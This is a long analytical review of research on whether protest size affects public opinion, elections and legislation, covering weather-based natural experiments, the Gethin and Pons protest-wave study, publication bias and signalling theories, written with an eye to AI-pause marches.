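Madestam and colleagues think one person attending a rally could produce several votes 19 months later because the rallies built local organisations, which then kept campaigning. They cite interviews by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that people who first met at a rally or other protest often started a local Tea Party group together.

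The numbers fit this account. Judging by profiles on Tea Party websites, counties that had stayed dry had about 13% more local organisers by July 2010, or roughly one extra organiser for every 11 extra protesters. Donations from these counties to one of the movement's main fundraising committees were 16% higher in 2009 and 14% higher in 2010. Good weather in 2009 also roughly doubled attendance at the 2010 rallies.

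In an October 2010 survey, people in dry districts were also about six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly (the average was 12%) and more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000.

Press coverage probably played a smaller part. In the week of the rallies, local newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party, a difference of 20% to 25%. The gap then mostly disappeared, returning only around a few important dates such as the April 2010 rallies.

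Legislators might instead have treated the size of the crowd as information about how many of their constituents cared, as in the economist Susanne Lohmann's signalling model. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this can fully explain their results. Members of Congress know when it has rained and can allow for a smaller crowd. Even if rain did hide how strongly constituents felt, members would have learned more from other sources over the following year, and those from wet and dry districts should have started to vote alike again. But the gap in voting was, if anything, wider in 2010 than in 2009.

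This last argument is weaker than it looks. The estimates for the two years are too imprecise to show that the gap grew, and among members who took part in every scored vote it barely changed, from 2.8 points to 3.2. Busy congressional offices also seem unlikely to allow for the weather when they judge a crowd. The survey is better evidence against pure learning, because it suggests that voters' opinions changed, not just legislators' knowledge of them. However, neither that result nor the effect on the 2009 voting scores remained statistically significant when Madestam and colleagues measured rain only within ten miles of a district's centre.

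If crowds influence policy by conveying information, an extra marcher adds influence just by being counted. But if they do so by building organisations, a marcher who never hears from the group again adds much less, and the benefit of a larger crowd depends on what the organisers do in the following weeks.

### The Women's March

About three million people, roughly six times the turnout of the Tea Party rallies, joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) first tried the method used to study the Tea Party rallies, which relies on rain reducing turnout. It didn't work because turnout at the Women's March was, if anything, slightly higher where it rained.

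They then used an algorithm to find which of 50 measures of the day's weather best predicted turnout. The best predictor was how warm the day was compared with a normal January. Average turnout was about 1% of a county's population, and a typical rise in temperature (one standard deviation) lowered it by 0.43 percentage points. They attribute this to people going running or gardening instead on mild winter days.

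Larreboure and González used temperature instead of rain to estimate the effect of 1,000 extra marchers in an average county, or one percentage point of its population. They found that female candidates' share of the vote in the 2018 House elections rose by about 10 points, and the combined share of women and ethnic minority candidates by about 13. Most of the gain went to white women. Female candidates gained about 2,500 votes, or two and a half per marcher, far fewer than the Tea Party estimate. About 1,500 more people voted.

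This supports the idea that larger crowds can affect an election almost two years later, but I give it less weight than the Tea Party result.

The study turned to temperature only after rain had failed, and searching through 50 measures is more likely to turn up a coincidence than testing one. It is reassuring that temperatures on the same date in earlier years didn't consistently predict turnout in 2017. Part of the 10-point gain may reflect where women happened to run, since a county can vote for a woman only if one is standing. The study also didn't measure how legislators voted once elected.

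### Earth Day

Between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. Some marched, but many went to talks at schools and universities or picked up litter. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) compared communities that had different amounts of rain that day and followed them for about two decades.

In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people who were under 20 in 1970 were less supportive of environmental spending if they lived where it had rained on the first Earth Day, in April 1970. About four millimetres of extra rain was associated with a small increase in opposition, of 0.08 standard deviations. Across all ages, the effect disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy added their full set of controls. Places with more rain that day also had slightly more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and more babies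 born with abnormalities in the 1980s.

Albion, Michigan, shows how one day could have such lasting effects. Residents cleared a stretch of river, and the site is still a park. The city opened a recycling centre, and Walt Pomeroy, the student who led the clean-up, made a career in environmental campaigning. Hungerman and Moorthy point out that Pomeroy might have done so anyway.

The study can't estimate the effect per participant because there is hardly any data on who took part. The best survey from the time included only 48 people who remembered joining a demonstration in 1970, and the estimated effect of rain on participation changes with the choice of controls. The study does give a reason not to judge a protest too early, because the effect on carbon monoxide became statistically significant only about five years after Earth Day.

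The more recent *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, which were part of a movement more like the Tea Party. Using both rain and difference-in-differences, it found that the protests raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 presidential election. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the finding because they rest on different assumptions.

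### Other ways rain could affect politics

The main objection to all these studies is that rain may affect the outcome by some route other than protest turnout. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, raised this problem for weather studies in general. Each study assumes that the weather works through a single channel, but the studies disagree about which one. If rain changes how many people protest and also how many people vote, for example, a researcher can't attribute all of rain's political effects to protest. In a review of 289 studies, Mellon counted 194 variables that could create this problem, and calculated that plausible effects through other channels were often large enough to overturn published results.

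Many of these side effects probably don't apply to a single day. One wet afternoon can't ruin a harvest and change how farmers vote, as a wet spring can. The more serious possibilities are that rain reduced press coverage directly or made the rallies less inspiring for those who came. Madestam and colleagues raise both possibilities and answer that the difference between wet and dry places would still show that the rallies mattered, however the rain weakened their effect.

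That is a good argument that the rallies achieved something, but it doesn't support the estimate of 12 votes per protester. If a sunny rally won votes partly because it was more fun and looked better in the newspaper, adding 500 people to a rally in the same weather would win fewer votes than the estimate implies.

There is some reason to suspect this. A simple comparison of counties with large and small rallies should exaggerate the effect of protest, because conservative enthusiasm raises both turnout and Republican votes. Yet the simple comparison gave smaller effects than the rain method in the Tea Party study, and the same happened with temperature in the Women's March study. Random errors in the crowd counts could explain this, because they make a simple comparison understate the effect. Another possible explanation is that the protesters who stay home in bad weather are unusually persuasive.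 But the same pattern would appear if the weather affected votes in some way other than by changing the size of the rallies.

Larreboure and González tested the press explanation by collecting almost 8,000 articles about the Women's March, and found no link between a county's temperature and the number published there. They also calculated that a side effect would have to be between 18% and 49% of the total effect of temperature, depending on the outcome, to make their results statistically indistinguishable from zero. They consider their results robust to small violations of the assumption, although 18% is a small margin.

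### Rain falls on neighbours too

A separate problem is that rain falls on whole regions at once. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman called the Tea Party study's use of rain clever and worth trying, but objected that wet and dry places differ in other ways and that rainfall in different places that day was correlated. If one weather system covered a region that was already turning toward or away from the Republicans, researchers could mistake the region's politics for an effect of the rallies.

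*Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) used simulations in which rain had no effect, and found that standard tests could still report an effect in up to 99% of cases when the outcome also followed regional trends. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall’s Effect on Turnout* describes a way to check for such false positives in studies of election-day rain, by replaying 73 years of real weather to see how often chance alone produces a similar result.

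Madestam and colleagues had already done something similar. In the county data, they found 627 April days between 1980 and 2008 on which it rained in at least a tenth of counties, and repeated their calculations as if the rallies had taken place in each day's weather. Rain on those days can't have affected attendance at the later Tea Party rallies, so any apparent effect on these placebo dates is a coincidence. If such coincidences are common, the result for the actual rally date is weak evidence of an effect.

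| Outcome | Placebo dates with a stronger effect in the same direction | Placebo dates with a stronger effect in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout at the 2009 rallies | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Local organisers | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Turnout at the 2010 rallies | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Republican vote in 2010 | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Legislators' conservative scores in 2010 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| All outcomes combined | 0.0% | 2.9% |

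Researchers usually want placebo dates, when rain affected no rally, to show an effect as large as the real one less than 5% of the time. The effect of rain on turnout easily meets this standard. The results for votes and for legislators meet it only if one ignores placebo dates on which rain appeared to help conservatives. Ignoring them is reasonable, because Madestam and colleagues had a clear reason to expect rain to hurt the movement. But when those dates are counted, about one placebo date in eleven shows a change in legislators' scores at least as large as the real one.

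Hungerman and Moorthy ran the same kind of test with about 500 dates. Their result for the attitudes of people who were under 20 on Earth Day held up well, at 1% to 2.4% depending on the survey measure, as did their result for birth abnormalities, at 1.2%. The carbon monoxide result was weaker, at 8%. They also found that rain on other days in April 1970 generally had no effect on later attitudes.

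The combined Tea Party result is harder to dismiss than any single one, because no placebo date produced as strong a pattern against the movement across all the outcomes. But those outcomes include donations, organisers and later rallies as well as votes in Congress, so the result supports the claim that larger rallies built a stronger movement more firmly than it supports the claim that 580 more people in a district changed how its representative voted.

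## The view that most protests change little, whatever their size

The studies of rain and temperature each examined one famous movement. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) examined every big surge of protest in the country over five years. They found that most surges set off a burst of tweets and internet searches and then changed very little. A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, added election results and the policies that politicians proposed and adopted. It also found minimal effects, except from the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

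If they are right, a bigger march for an AI pause would mostly bring more attention for a week. Their work is good evidence that large protests rarely change public opinion within a few months, but much weaker evidence that size makes no difference.

### Fourteen waves of protest

Gethin and Pons used records from the Crowd Counting Consortium, a research project that collects public reports of American protests. It listed about 110,000 events between January 2017 and May 2022. They sorted 92,000 of these by topic and looked for sudden jumps in the monthly numbers of protests and protesters. They found 14 protest waves on topics that national surveys also covered.

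The 14 waves varied widely in size. The first Women's March, in January 2017, had more than four million recorded participants within two weeks. The March for Our Lives, a 2018 campaign for gun control, had the most separate events, almost 5,500. Protests against a possible war with Iran in January 2020 and another Women's March that October each had fewer than 30,000 recorded participants. All the waves were for liberal causes, so the study includes no conservative movement like the Tea Party.

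Gethin and Pons then made three comparisons.

1. They compared the whole country before and after each wave began. This captures any effect that reached people through television or social media, but also the effect of whatever set the protests off.
2. They repeated this for six waves that organisers had planned months ahead: the March for Science, the 2019 climate strike and four Women's Marches. No sudden event triggered these, so a change in opinion is more likely to come from the protest itself.
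3. They used difference-in-differences to compare counties that had at least one protest in the 30 days after a wave began with counties that had none.

The planned waves are also an imperfect test, because other political news could easily have moved opinion at the same time. The first Women's March took place the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, and the one in October 2020 came a few weeks before a presidential election.

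### Attention rose, but opinion mostly didn't

The table gives the average results from the 2024 version. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies.

| Outcome | Whole country, before and after | Planned waves only | Places with more protest, compared with places with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on the issue | +0.9 SD | +0.6 SD | +1.1 SD |
| Google searches on the issue | +1.7 SD | +0.7 SD | +0.5 SD |
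| People naming the issue among the country's three most important problems | +0.15 SD in the first month | About +0.05 SD, gone after a month | No clear change |
| Liberal answers on policy | +0.8 percentage points | No clear change | No clear change; more than 1 point ruled out |
| Support for Trump in 2020 | No clear change; more than 1 point ruled out | No clear change | No clear change; more than 3 points ruled out |

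Tweets and searches were back to normal within about two weeks. Counties that hold protests tend to differ from others in their politics, education and racial make-up, and these differences explain some of the apparent local effect on tweets and searches. Once Gethin and Pons allowed for them, the estimates for both in the last column shrank by about four fifths.

The polls on important problems come closest here to measuring salience. Nationally, concern about the protesters' issue rose and then faded over three or four months. The rise in liberal answers on policy came almost entirely from the Floyd protests.

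The results on opinion are less broad than the total of 14 waves suggests. The best estimates come from a daily survey with almost 500,000 interviews, which ran from July 2019 to January 2021 and covered only five of the waves, including the small Women's March of October 2020. An annual survey covered ten waves, but for most questions it gave just one reading before the protests and one after.

### Bills and laws

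Politicians responded much as the public did. According to the revised version, the Floyd protests increased legislative activity on racial issues, but protests in general had minimal effects on the policies politicians proposed and adopted.

More legislative activity doesn't necessarily mean more laws. Congress passed no police reform after 2020, but *The Politics of Police Reform in the States* describes a "quiet revolution" in state legislatures and credits the Black Lives Matter movement with concrete effects on policing. The protests would look like a failure if judged by Congress alone. Policing in the United States is mostly a state and local matter, so the movement could seek reforms in 50 state legislatures.

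The same thing seems to have happened on a smaller scale a few years earlier, after a series of police killings in 2014. Political Science Now's *Will the recent Black Lives Matter protests lead to police reform?* describes a study of newspaper coverage and state legislation. Major newspapers published about 14 times as many articles on policing in 2014 as in 2013. Compared with 2013, state legislatures passed three times as many police reform bills in 2014, 12 times as many in 2015 and five times as many in 2016. The researchers suggest that legislators learn what protesters want from coverage of protests. But this is a correlation, and the killings could have led to the coverage, the protests and the bills.

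### The protests or the killing?

The Floyd protests raise the same problem. In the daily survey, the share of liberal answers on racial issues rose by about four percentage points nationally after the protests began, and the share of people who intended to vote for Trump fell by two or three points. But when Gethin and Pons compared counties, views moved only one or two points further in counties with protests than in those without, and that difference didn't hold after they adjusted for county characteristics.

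Opinion therefore changed by a similar amount whether or not anyone protested nearby. Gethin and Pons cite an earlier study by Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman that found the same. The killing and the news about it may have changed people's minds, with the protests adding little, or the protests may have changed minds through national television, which reached every county. Comparing counties can't show which explanation is right. Gethin and Pons accept that the killing and its coverage may have been responsible. The same doubt applies to the bills on racial issues, since legislators were following the same news.

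Klein Teeselink and Melios found a clearer local effect. They estimated that the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote rose by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with at least one protest, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*. Turnout didn't change, so the protests seem to have won over people who would have voted anyway. In King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*, Klein Teeselink said that the movement may have decided the election, in which Joe Biden won Georgia by about 12,000 votes and Arizona by about 10,500.

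In *Do protests work?*, a critical review of research on protest, Dickens (2025) points out that the rain analysis failed a placebo test. Klein Teeselink and Melios checked whether rain in nine other fortnights also appeared to predict the change in votes, and in six of them it did. Rain about a month before the protests had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during them. They suggest this is partly because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks, so rain in April is a sign of rain in June. Dickens wasn't convinced and left the study out of the review's main estimates. The difference-in-differences half of the study doesn't depend on rain, but it assumes that Floyd's death would have affected voters in both sets of counties equally.

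### Were the larger marches really larger?

Gethin and Pons doubt that only movements above a certain size change opinion, because the Floyd protests weren't the largest in their data. The Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives each had more recorded participants, but none had a consistent effect on opinion or voting.

This argument depends on headcounts, which are missing for more than half of the events in the database. Gethin and Pons treated the missing counts as zero, so their totals are minimums. These gaps could easily change the ranking. The Floyd protests took place in 1,381 counties, more than any other wave, and many small rallies called at short notice are probably harder to count than a march planned for months.

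By other estimates, the Floyd protests were by far the largest. Lo Faso (2026), in *Where Do Protests Win or Lose Votes?*, cites a New York Times figure of 15 to 26 million participants in the first weeks, or roughly 5% to 8% of the population. The first Women's March, at a little over four million, involved about 1.2%. On those numbers, the one wave that clearly coincided with a change in opinion was also the only one to involve more than 3.5% of Americans. The study therefore can't rule out a threshold above 1.2%. But this doesn't confirm the 3.5% rule, which concerns the largest single event, and Floyd's killing is an obvious alternative explanation for the change in opinion.

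Gethin and Pons also had much better polling for the Floyd protests than for the three marches they call larger. The daily survey, which shows the Floyd effect most clearly, began more than a year after those marches. The annual survey allows a fairer comparison, at least with the first Women's March and the March for Our Lives. In that survey, the Floyd effect is small and depends on the choice of controls. The Floyd protests still stand out in the revised version of the paper, which also uses election results and legislative records, so the contrast is probably not just a product of the polling.

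Size does seem to have affected how much attention a wave received. The six planned waves averaged about 600 protests each, compared with 1,800 for the others, and produced a smaller rise in tweets and searches. Searches for the word "protest" itself rose by 0.3 standard deviations for the planned waves and 1.2 for all the waves together. From this, Gethin and Pons concluded that the planned waves attracted less attention because they were weaker, and not simply because they lacked a dramatic trigger.

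### Why the rain studies found larger effects

Many researchers remain more optimistic than Gethin and Pons. *Will historic protests against ICE shape the midterms?* (Chenoweth, 2026), published just before the November 2026 midterm elections, pointed to "strong associations" between protest and American election results, including those of 2010 and 2018. The studies of the Tea Party and the Women's March go further and claim causal effects on those two elections.

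The findings on votes conflict less than they seem to. Rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies lowered the Republican share of the 2010 vote by about 1.6 percentage points. In the 2024 version of their paper, Gethin and Pons's comparison of counties could rule out only changes in support for Trump of more than three points, so it could have missed an effect as large as the Tea Party's. Their national comparison is more precise, but it averages a handful of protest waves that may have had little in common.

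They also measured protest more crudely. For most of their analysis, they recorded only whether a county had a protest, so a vigil of 20 people counted the same as a march of 100,000. They did this because so many headcounts were missing, and they checked their results using turnout as a share of population. But errors in the turnout figures would tend to hide a real effect. Gethin and Pons reply that the same records predict where tweets and searches rose. This is reassuring, although most of the relationship disappeared once they adjusted for the kind of county.

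Slow persuasion looks unlikely. Gethin and Pons followed most waves for only a few months, so they could have missed later effects. The Tea Party's effect on votes appeared 19 months after the rallies, and some of Earth Day's apparent effects took years. But for four waves, Gethin and Pons could track answers to nine policy questions over several years, and after three years they could still rule out a change of more than one point.

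Slow organising is a more plausible explanation. The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked mainly by leaving behind local groups and getting conservatives to vote, and a survey of policy views could miss most of that. Gethin and Pons found no general increase in plans to vote, but they asked about this only in the months before the 2020 election. They also describe many recent movements as spontaneous and short of stable leadership, which suggests that these movements left less organisation behind than the Tea Party did. Both sets of results could then be correct, because protests that rarely change minds can still matter if they recruit people who keep working afterwards.

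The 2017 Women's March appears in both bodies of research, so it offers the most direct comparison. Larreboure and González found that it raised the vote for female candidates in 2018, while Gethin and Pons found no consistent effect on opinion. Both results could be right if the march persuaded people who already believed in gender equality to vote, or to vote for a woman, but the results would also differ in this way if Larreboure and González's temperature-based finding was a fluke.

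### What county averages hide

Comparing counties is a poor way to study protests if their effects are much more local or much more widespread than a county. *Did Black Lives Matter Protests Change Public Opinion?* matched an opinion survey in Iowa with the sites of protests in 2020. People who lived closer to a protest were more supportive of the movement, but only within a few miles. Protests usually take place in towns, where people may already have been more supportive.

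Lo Faso made a more careful comparison, using the locations of 7,920 Floyd protests and mobile phone data showing which neighbourhoods the participants came from. Comparing neighbourhoods within the same postal district makes it less likely that the results reflect differences between town and country. Areas where participants lived moved towards the Democrats by about 137,000 votes in total, while areas within three kilometres of a protest moved towards the Republicans by about 87,000. After adding the effect on people who lived farther away, Lo Faso couldn't distinguish the overall effect from zero.

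This would explain why a study of whole counties could find no effect even though the protests had affected thousands of voters. It also suggests a very small effect per protester. If 15 to 26 million people took part, 137,000 votes is about one for every 110 to 190 participants, while the Tea Party study estimated about 12.6 votes for each extra protester. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lo Faso's covers only metropolitan areas and leaves out any effect that was the same across a postal district. Even so, it is hard to believe that both describe the normal effect of an extra protester.

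Part of the gap may come from how researchers treat neighbouring counties. In an earlier version of their paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios warned that the usual rain method overstates the effect of protest if it ignores links between these counties. After adjusting for those links, they estimated that the Democratic vote share rose by 3.3 points when an extra 1% of a county's population protested. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 11.9 points, close to those for other movements. Dickens replies that the adjustment removes too much, because any votes a rally wins in a neighbouring county are part of its effect.

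Nationwide effects are even harder to measure, and the difficulty grows with the size of the wave of protests. In March 2026, protests for immigrants' rights took place in just over 30% of American counties, but according to Chenoweth those counties contain 80% of the population. The counties left for comparison were mostly thinly populated, and people there saw the same national news.

### Famous successes and missing failures

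Researchers are more likely to study a movement that seems to have mattered, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect (publication bias). Together, these tendencies could make protest look effective even if most protests achieve nothing. Gethin and Pons largely avoid the first problem because they chose protest waves by a rule rather than by reputation.

Dickens tried to find out how much publication bias might matter. The review considers only natural experiments, in which chance events such as rain affect where people protest. Its five studies cover the Tea Party, the Women's March, Earth Day, the Floyd protests and violent protests in the 1960s. Omar Wasow, who used rain to study the 1960s protests, found that the violence reduced the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 points. Dickens disclosed a 2024 donation to PauseAI US, which organises protests,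 and a preference for finding that protests work.

With the study of the Floyd protests left out, only the Tea Party and Women's March studies gave comparable figures for the effect of each extra protester. Dickens combined them and estimated that the favoured side's vote share rises by about 12 points (standard error 4) when an extra 1% of the population protests. A second estimate, which didn't depend on turnout figures, put the effect of weather on protest days at about 1.6 points of vote share. It drew on three studies, but for the Earth Day study Dickens had to use attitudes to environmental spending in place of votes.

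To test for publication bias, Dickens then invented a failed study to match each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero.

| Estimate | Published studies only | With one invented failure for each |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in vote share when an extra 1% of the population protests | 12.0 points (standard error 4.0) | 6.4 points (standard error 4.0) |
| Effect of the weather on vote share | 1.6 points (standard error 0.5) | 0.8 points (standard error 0.4) |

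The first estimate is then no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second barely is. Dickens calls this test deliberately conservative, but it may not be, because it assumes only one hidden failure for every published success. Gethin and Pons found 13 protest waves with little lasting effect and one possible success. Their methods may have missed the effects of some of those 13, so the true ratio is uncertain. Dickens considered only natural experiments, so the calculation excludes Gethin and Pons's results.

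Laboratory research also shows some sign of publication bias. Dickens cites a review of 16 studies, most of them experiments on how people react to descriptions of protests. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, but the gap disappeared when the reviewers allowed for differences in the kinds of protest.

Dickens is 90% confident that protests work "in certain contexts". Gethin and Pons's findings are consistent with this, because a single real success is enough to show that protests can work. But an organiser deciding whether to spend a year's budget on a march also needs to know how often protests work, and Gethin and Pons's 14 protest waves are better evidence of that than a few famous cases. Dickens is also unsure whether the results apply to small protests or radical demands, since all the movements studied were large and nationwide.

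### Social Change Lab's more favourable review

Dickens was partly checking a 2022 review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements. The review drew on a wider range of evidence, including studies that couldn't establish cause and effect. Özden and Glover had strong confidence that protest movements can achieve their intended outcomes in North America and Western Europe, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2% to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%.

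Dickens agreed with these ratings but thought Özden and Glover trusted individual studies too much. For example, they described a comparison of similar counties as mimicking an experiment, although the counties with protests might already have been changing. They also treated the rain study of the Floyd protests as proof of a causal effect. Dickens thought "strong" could reasonably be lowered to "medium".

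A critic in the online discussion of *Protest movements*, a forum page about the review, made the more basic objection that counting studies with significant results proves little, because about one study in 20 will find a significant effect where none exists. The critic also doubted surveys of the British public taken before and after major protests, since people may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. And the review wasn't about the typical protest, but didn't say clearly which protests it was about.

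Social Change Lab was much less optimistic about policy. It had low confidence that protest movements can influence policy, because the evidence was mixed, and low confidence that they can influence policymakers' beliefs, because there was hardly any evidence. Dickens didn't assess these ratings, saying that no natural experiment had tested the claims. That overlooks the Tea Party study, which measured roll-call votes in Congress, but one such uncertain result would hardly justify a higher rating.

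## The view that legislators respond to who protests and at what cost

The studies of rain and of protest waves mostly treated all protesters alike, but legislators may not. A legislator learns almost nothing from another march by activists who turn out every month. But if people who have never protested give up a day's pay to join a march, they probably care a great deal and may vote accordingly. Protest is then a costly signal, an action that shows how much people care because it takes time or money or carries risk, and a small crowd can send a stronger signal than a large one.

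This idea is encouraging for a movement whose largest march drew at most 1,000 people. But the theory is better developed than the evidence for it, and legislators might give less weight to some of the people most likely to join an AI march.

### How a crowd conveys information

The best-known version of the theory is the signalling model in Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). In the model, each person has some private information about whether a policy should change. A political leader can't observe this information directly and sees only how many people protest.

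1. Protest is costly, so people who are nearly indifferent between the policies stay at home whatever they know.
2. Some people want change so badly that they protest whatever they know. Lohmann calls them extremists. Their presence reveals nothing about whether change is a good idea.
3. Other extremists stay at home whatever they know, hoping that the leader will decide without the facts.
4. That leaves moderates who care enough to act. They protest only if their own information points towards change, so only their turnout is informative.
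5. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd and changes policy if the remainder, the estimated number of active moderates, exceeds a threshold.

Someone who has believed for ten years that AI will kill everyone will march regardless of what the latest AI system can do. A legislator learns more when a nurse with no strong views joins a protest after seeing an AI system make dangerous mistakes at work.

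Lohmann's threshold applies to the estimated number of active moderates and, unlike the 3.5% rule, isn't tied to a fixed share of the population. A leader who is already close to changing a policy might need to see very few active moderates.

An example with invented numbers shows how a protest of 500 people could tell a legislator more than one of 5,000. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that voters in the district are worried enough about AI for it to affect the next election. Then 5,000 people march for an AI pause, but these people march for every cause and would have come whether or not other voters were worried. The legislator's estimate therefore stays at 20%.

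In another district, a legislator who also starts at 20% expects no march at all, and 500 people turn up from churches and a nurses' union that have never protested before. Suppose the chance of such a march is 60% if worry is widespread and 5% if it isn't. The probability that worry is widespread is then

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75%.

A large march can even hurt its cause if fewer people come than expected. If the first legislator expected 5,000 people and only 3,000 came, they would reasonably conclude that the movement was losing support. Lohmann later used similar reasoning to explain the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which played a crucial part in the East German revolution of 1989. She argued that a protest's effect depends on the difference between actual and expected turnout.

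The example assumes that the legislator can tell newcomers from regulars, which is hard from a photograph of a crowd. Organisers also have a reason to exaggerate how many newcomers they attracted, and a sensible legislator will allow for that. If organisers make marching easier by paying for coaches, they will probably increase the size of the crowd but reduce how much the legislator can learn from each person's attendance.

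Legislators should also consider the people who don't protest. Hardly anyone marches in favour of AI, but that doesn't show that everyone wants a pause, because people who benefit from AI a little have no reason to march.

### Does surprise matter in practice?

The best evidence that surprise matters comes from autocracies. Johansen's *Unsurprising Protests* (2025) analysed 15,650 country-months of data on protests against autocratic governments. Larger protests were more likely to win concessions, but size made less difference in autocracies with stronger democratic institutions. Johansen argues that institutions such as elections already show the government how large the opposition is, so it learns less from a big crowd.

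That is plausible, but such countries differ in other ways. Protest may be safer there, for example, which would make each protester's presence a weaker signal even if the crowd's size surprised everyone.

Johansen also cites a study of Muslim-majority countries, where protests tend to be larger on Fridays because people join them after prayers. The extra turnout made concessions less likely. This fits the theory well, because people who are already out can join more easily and the government expects a bigger crowd on Fridays.

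If protests work by informing legislators, their size should matter even less in a democracy, where polls already show whether voters favour regulating AI. A march would have to show how much voters care about the issue to tell legislators something new. Madestam and colleagues, though, doubted that this kind of information could fully explain the Tea Party's effect on Congress.

### Protest by people with few resources

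LaGina Gause, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, built a theory around salience. In Gause's model, legislators already know what a group wants but not how much it cares. Supporting any group has a downside for a legislator, so legislators want to support only the groups that care a lot. Protest helps them identify those groups, but only if protesting is hard enough to deter groups that care less.

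A salaried consultant can take an afternoon off to march about a minor grievance, but a cleaner paid by the hour would lose wages and perhaps the job, and so will probably march only about something important. Legislators should therefore respond more to protest by people with few resources, the opposite of what one would expect if money buys influence.

*Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) tested this view using roll-call votes in the three US Congresses from 1991 to early 1997 and *New York Times* reports of protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters. They were also more likely to support protests by racial and ethnic minorities, low-income people and grassroots groups than protests by groups with more resources.

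On this view, legislators respond to people who take great risks to protest because they want to be re-elected. According to UC San Diego Today's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause's data suggest that these protesters are also motivated to hold politicians to account when they vote. Gause adds that legislators often want to address a problem but don't manage to improve much, citing attempts at police reform after the George Floyd protests.

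The result may be misleading because the *New York Times* reports only some protests. A well-funded organisation with a press officer might get a dull rally into the paper, while a group of poor tenants might have to do something dramatic to be covered. The tenants' protest could then appear more effective because it was more dramatic, not because it cost them more. Local conditions could also explain the result, since the same injustice might both lead people to protest and persuade their representative to vote for reform.

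Districts with many poor or minority residents also tend to elect representatives who already agree with those residents, so the representatives' support may not be a response to protest. Gause's book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, partly addresses this problem by comparing different kinds of legislators. Their party, race and electoral vulnerability affected how strongly they responded to protest by low-resource groups, but rarely changed the direction of the response.

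### Ten protests for a 1% change

Daniel Gillion, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives size a larger role. In *The Political Power of Protest*, he describes politicians as gathering information from protests and judging each one by several features together. They learn little from a strike by fifteen employees, but much more when ten thousand people march on a state capital for several days, with an organisation behind them and arrests at the end.

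The book begins with the civil rights protests in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. Police arrested so many people that they used school buses to take them to overfilled jails, and television viewers saw officers turn dogs and water hoses on children. The share of Americans who thought racial issues should be the government's top priority rose from 8% in 1962 to more than 52% in 1963. President John F. Kennedy, who had done little about race until then, proposed sweeping reforms, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year. Birmingham is a good example of protesters enduring great hardship, but politicians saw their suffering, their numbers and the television pictures all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

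Gillion's estimate for Congress is much less dramatic. In data from the 1960s to the 1990s, members became about 1% more likely to support a bill that protesters favoured for every ten protests in their district, as Gillion found. A protest was more noticeable to politicians if it

- lasted longer than a day;
- involved more than 100 people;
- had a political organisation behind it;
- drew a police presence;
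- led to arrests, injuries or damage to property;
- or led to a death.

The size requirement is only 100 people. London's AI marches have easily passed it, but neither of the two October walkout sites with reported figures did. Meeting it doesn't mean a protest will change a vote, because even ten protests had only a small effect. That effect also came from protests in a legislator's own district, and the AI movement has held its biggest marches in just two cities.

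Other researchers have disagreed about whether protests by minorities worked. Gillion describes research that linked the riots of the 1960s to higher welfare spending and later research that found no such link. Between 1960 and 1980, several city governments in California ignored protests by minority groups unless the groups also had a multiracial coalition and an effort to win elections. Even if these protests took great effort or risk, that apparently wasn't enough to get a response.

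### What Belgian politicians said after watching a protest

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by showing politicians protests that differ only in ways the researchers choose. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) did this in *Demonstrating Power* with 269 Belgian politicians: 251 members of parliament, 12 ministers and six party leaders. About 65% of those invited took part, which is a high rate for such busy people.

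Wouters and Walgrave wanted to test a claim by the sociologist Charles Tilly that protesters influence the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They made 32 versions of a fictional television report, about a minute long, on a march in Brussels for a clearer and more humane asylum policy. Each politician watched two versions and answered questions after each one on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher their answers were, on average, for the stronger version of each feature.

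| Feature | Weaker version | Stronger version | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the protesters | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken windows and arrests | Calm and peaceful | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| Unity | Some marched for peace in Syria instead | One clear demand | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| Numbers | About 500, far fewer than expected | More than 5,000, far more than expected | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
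| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero.

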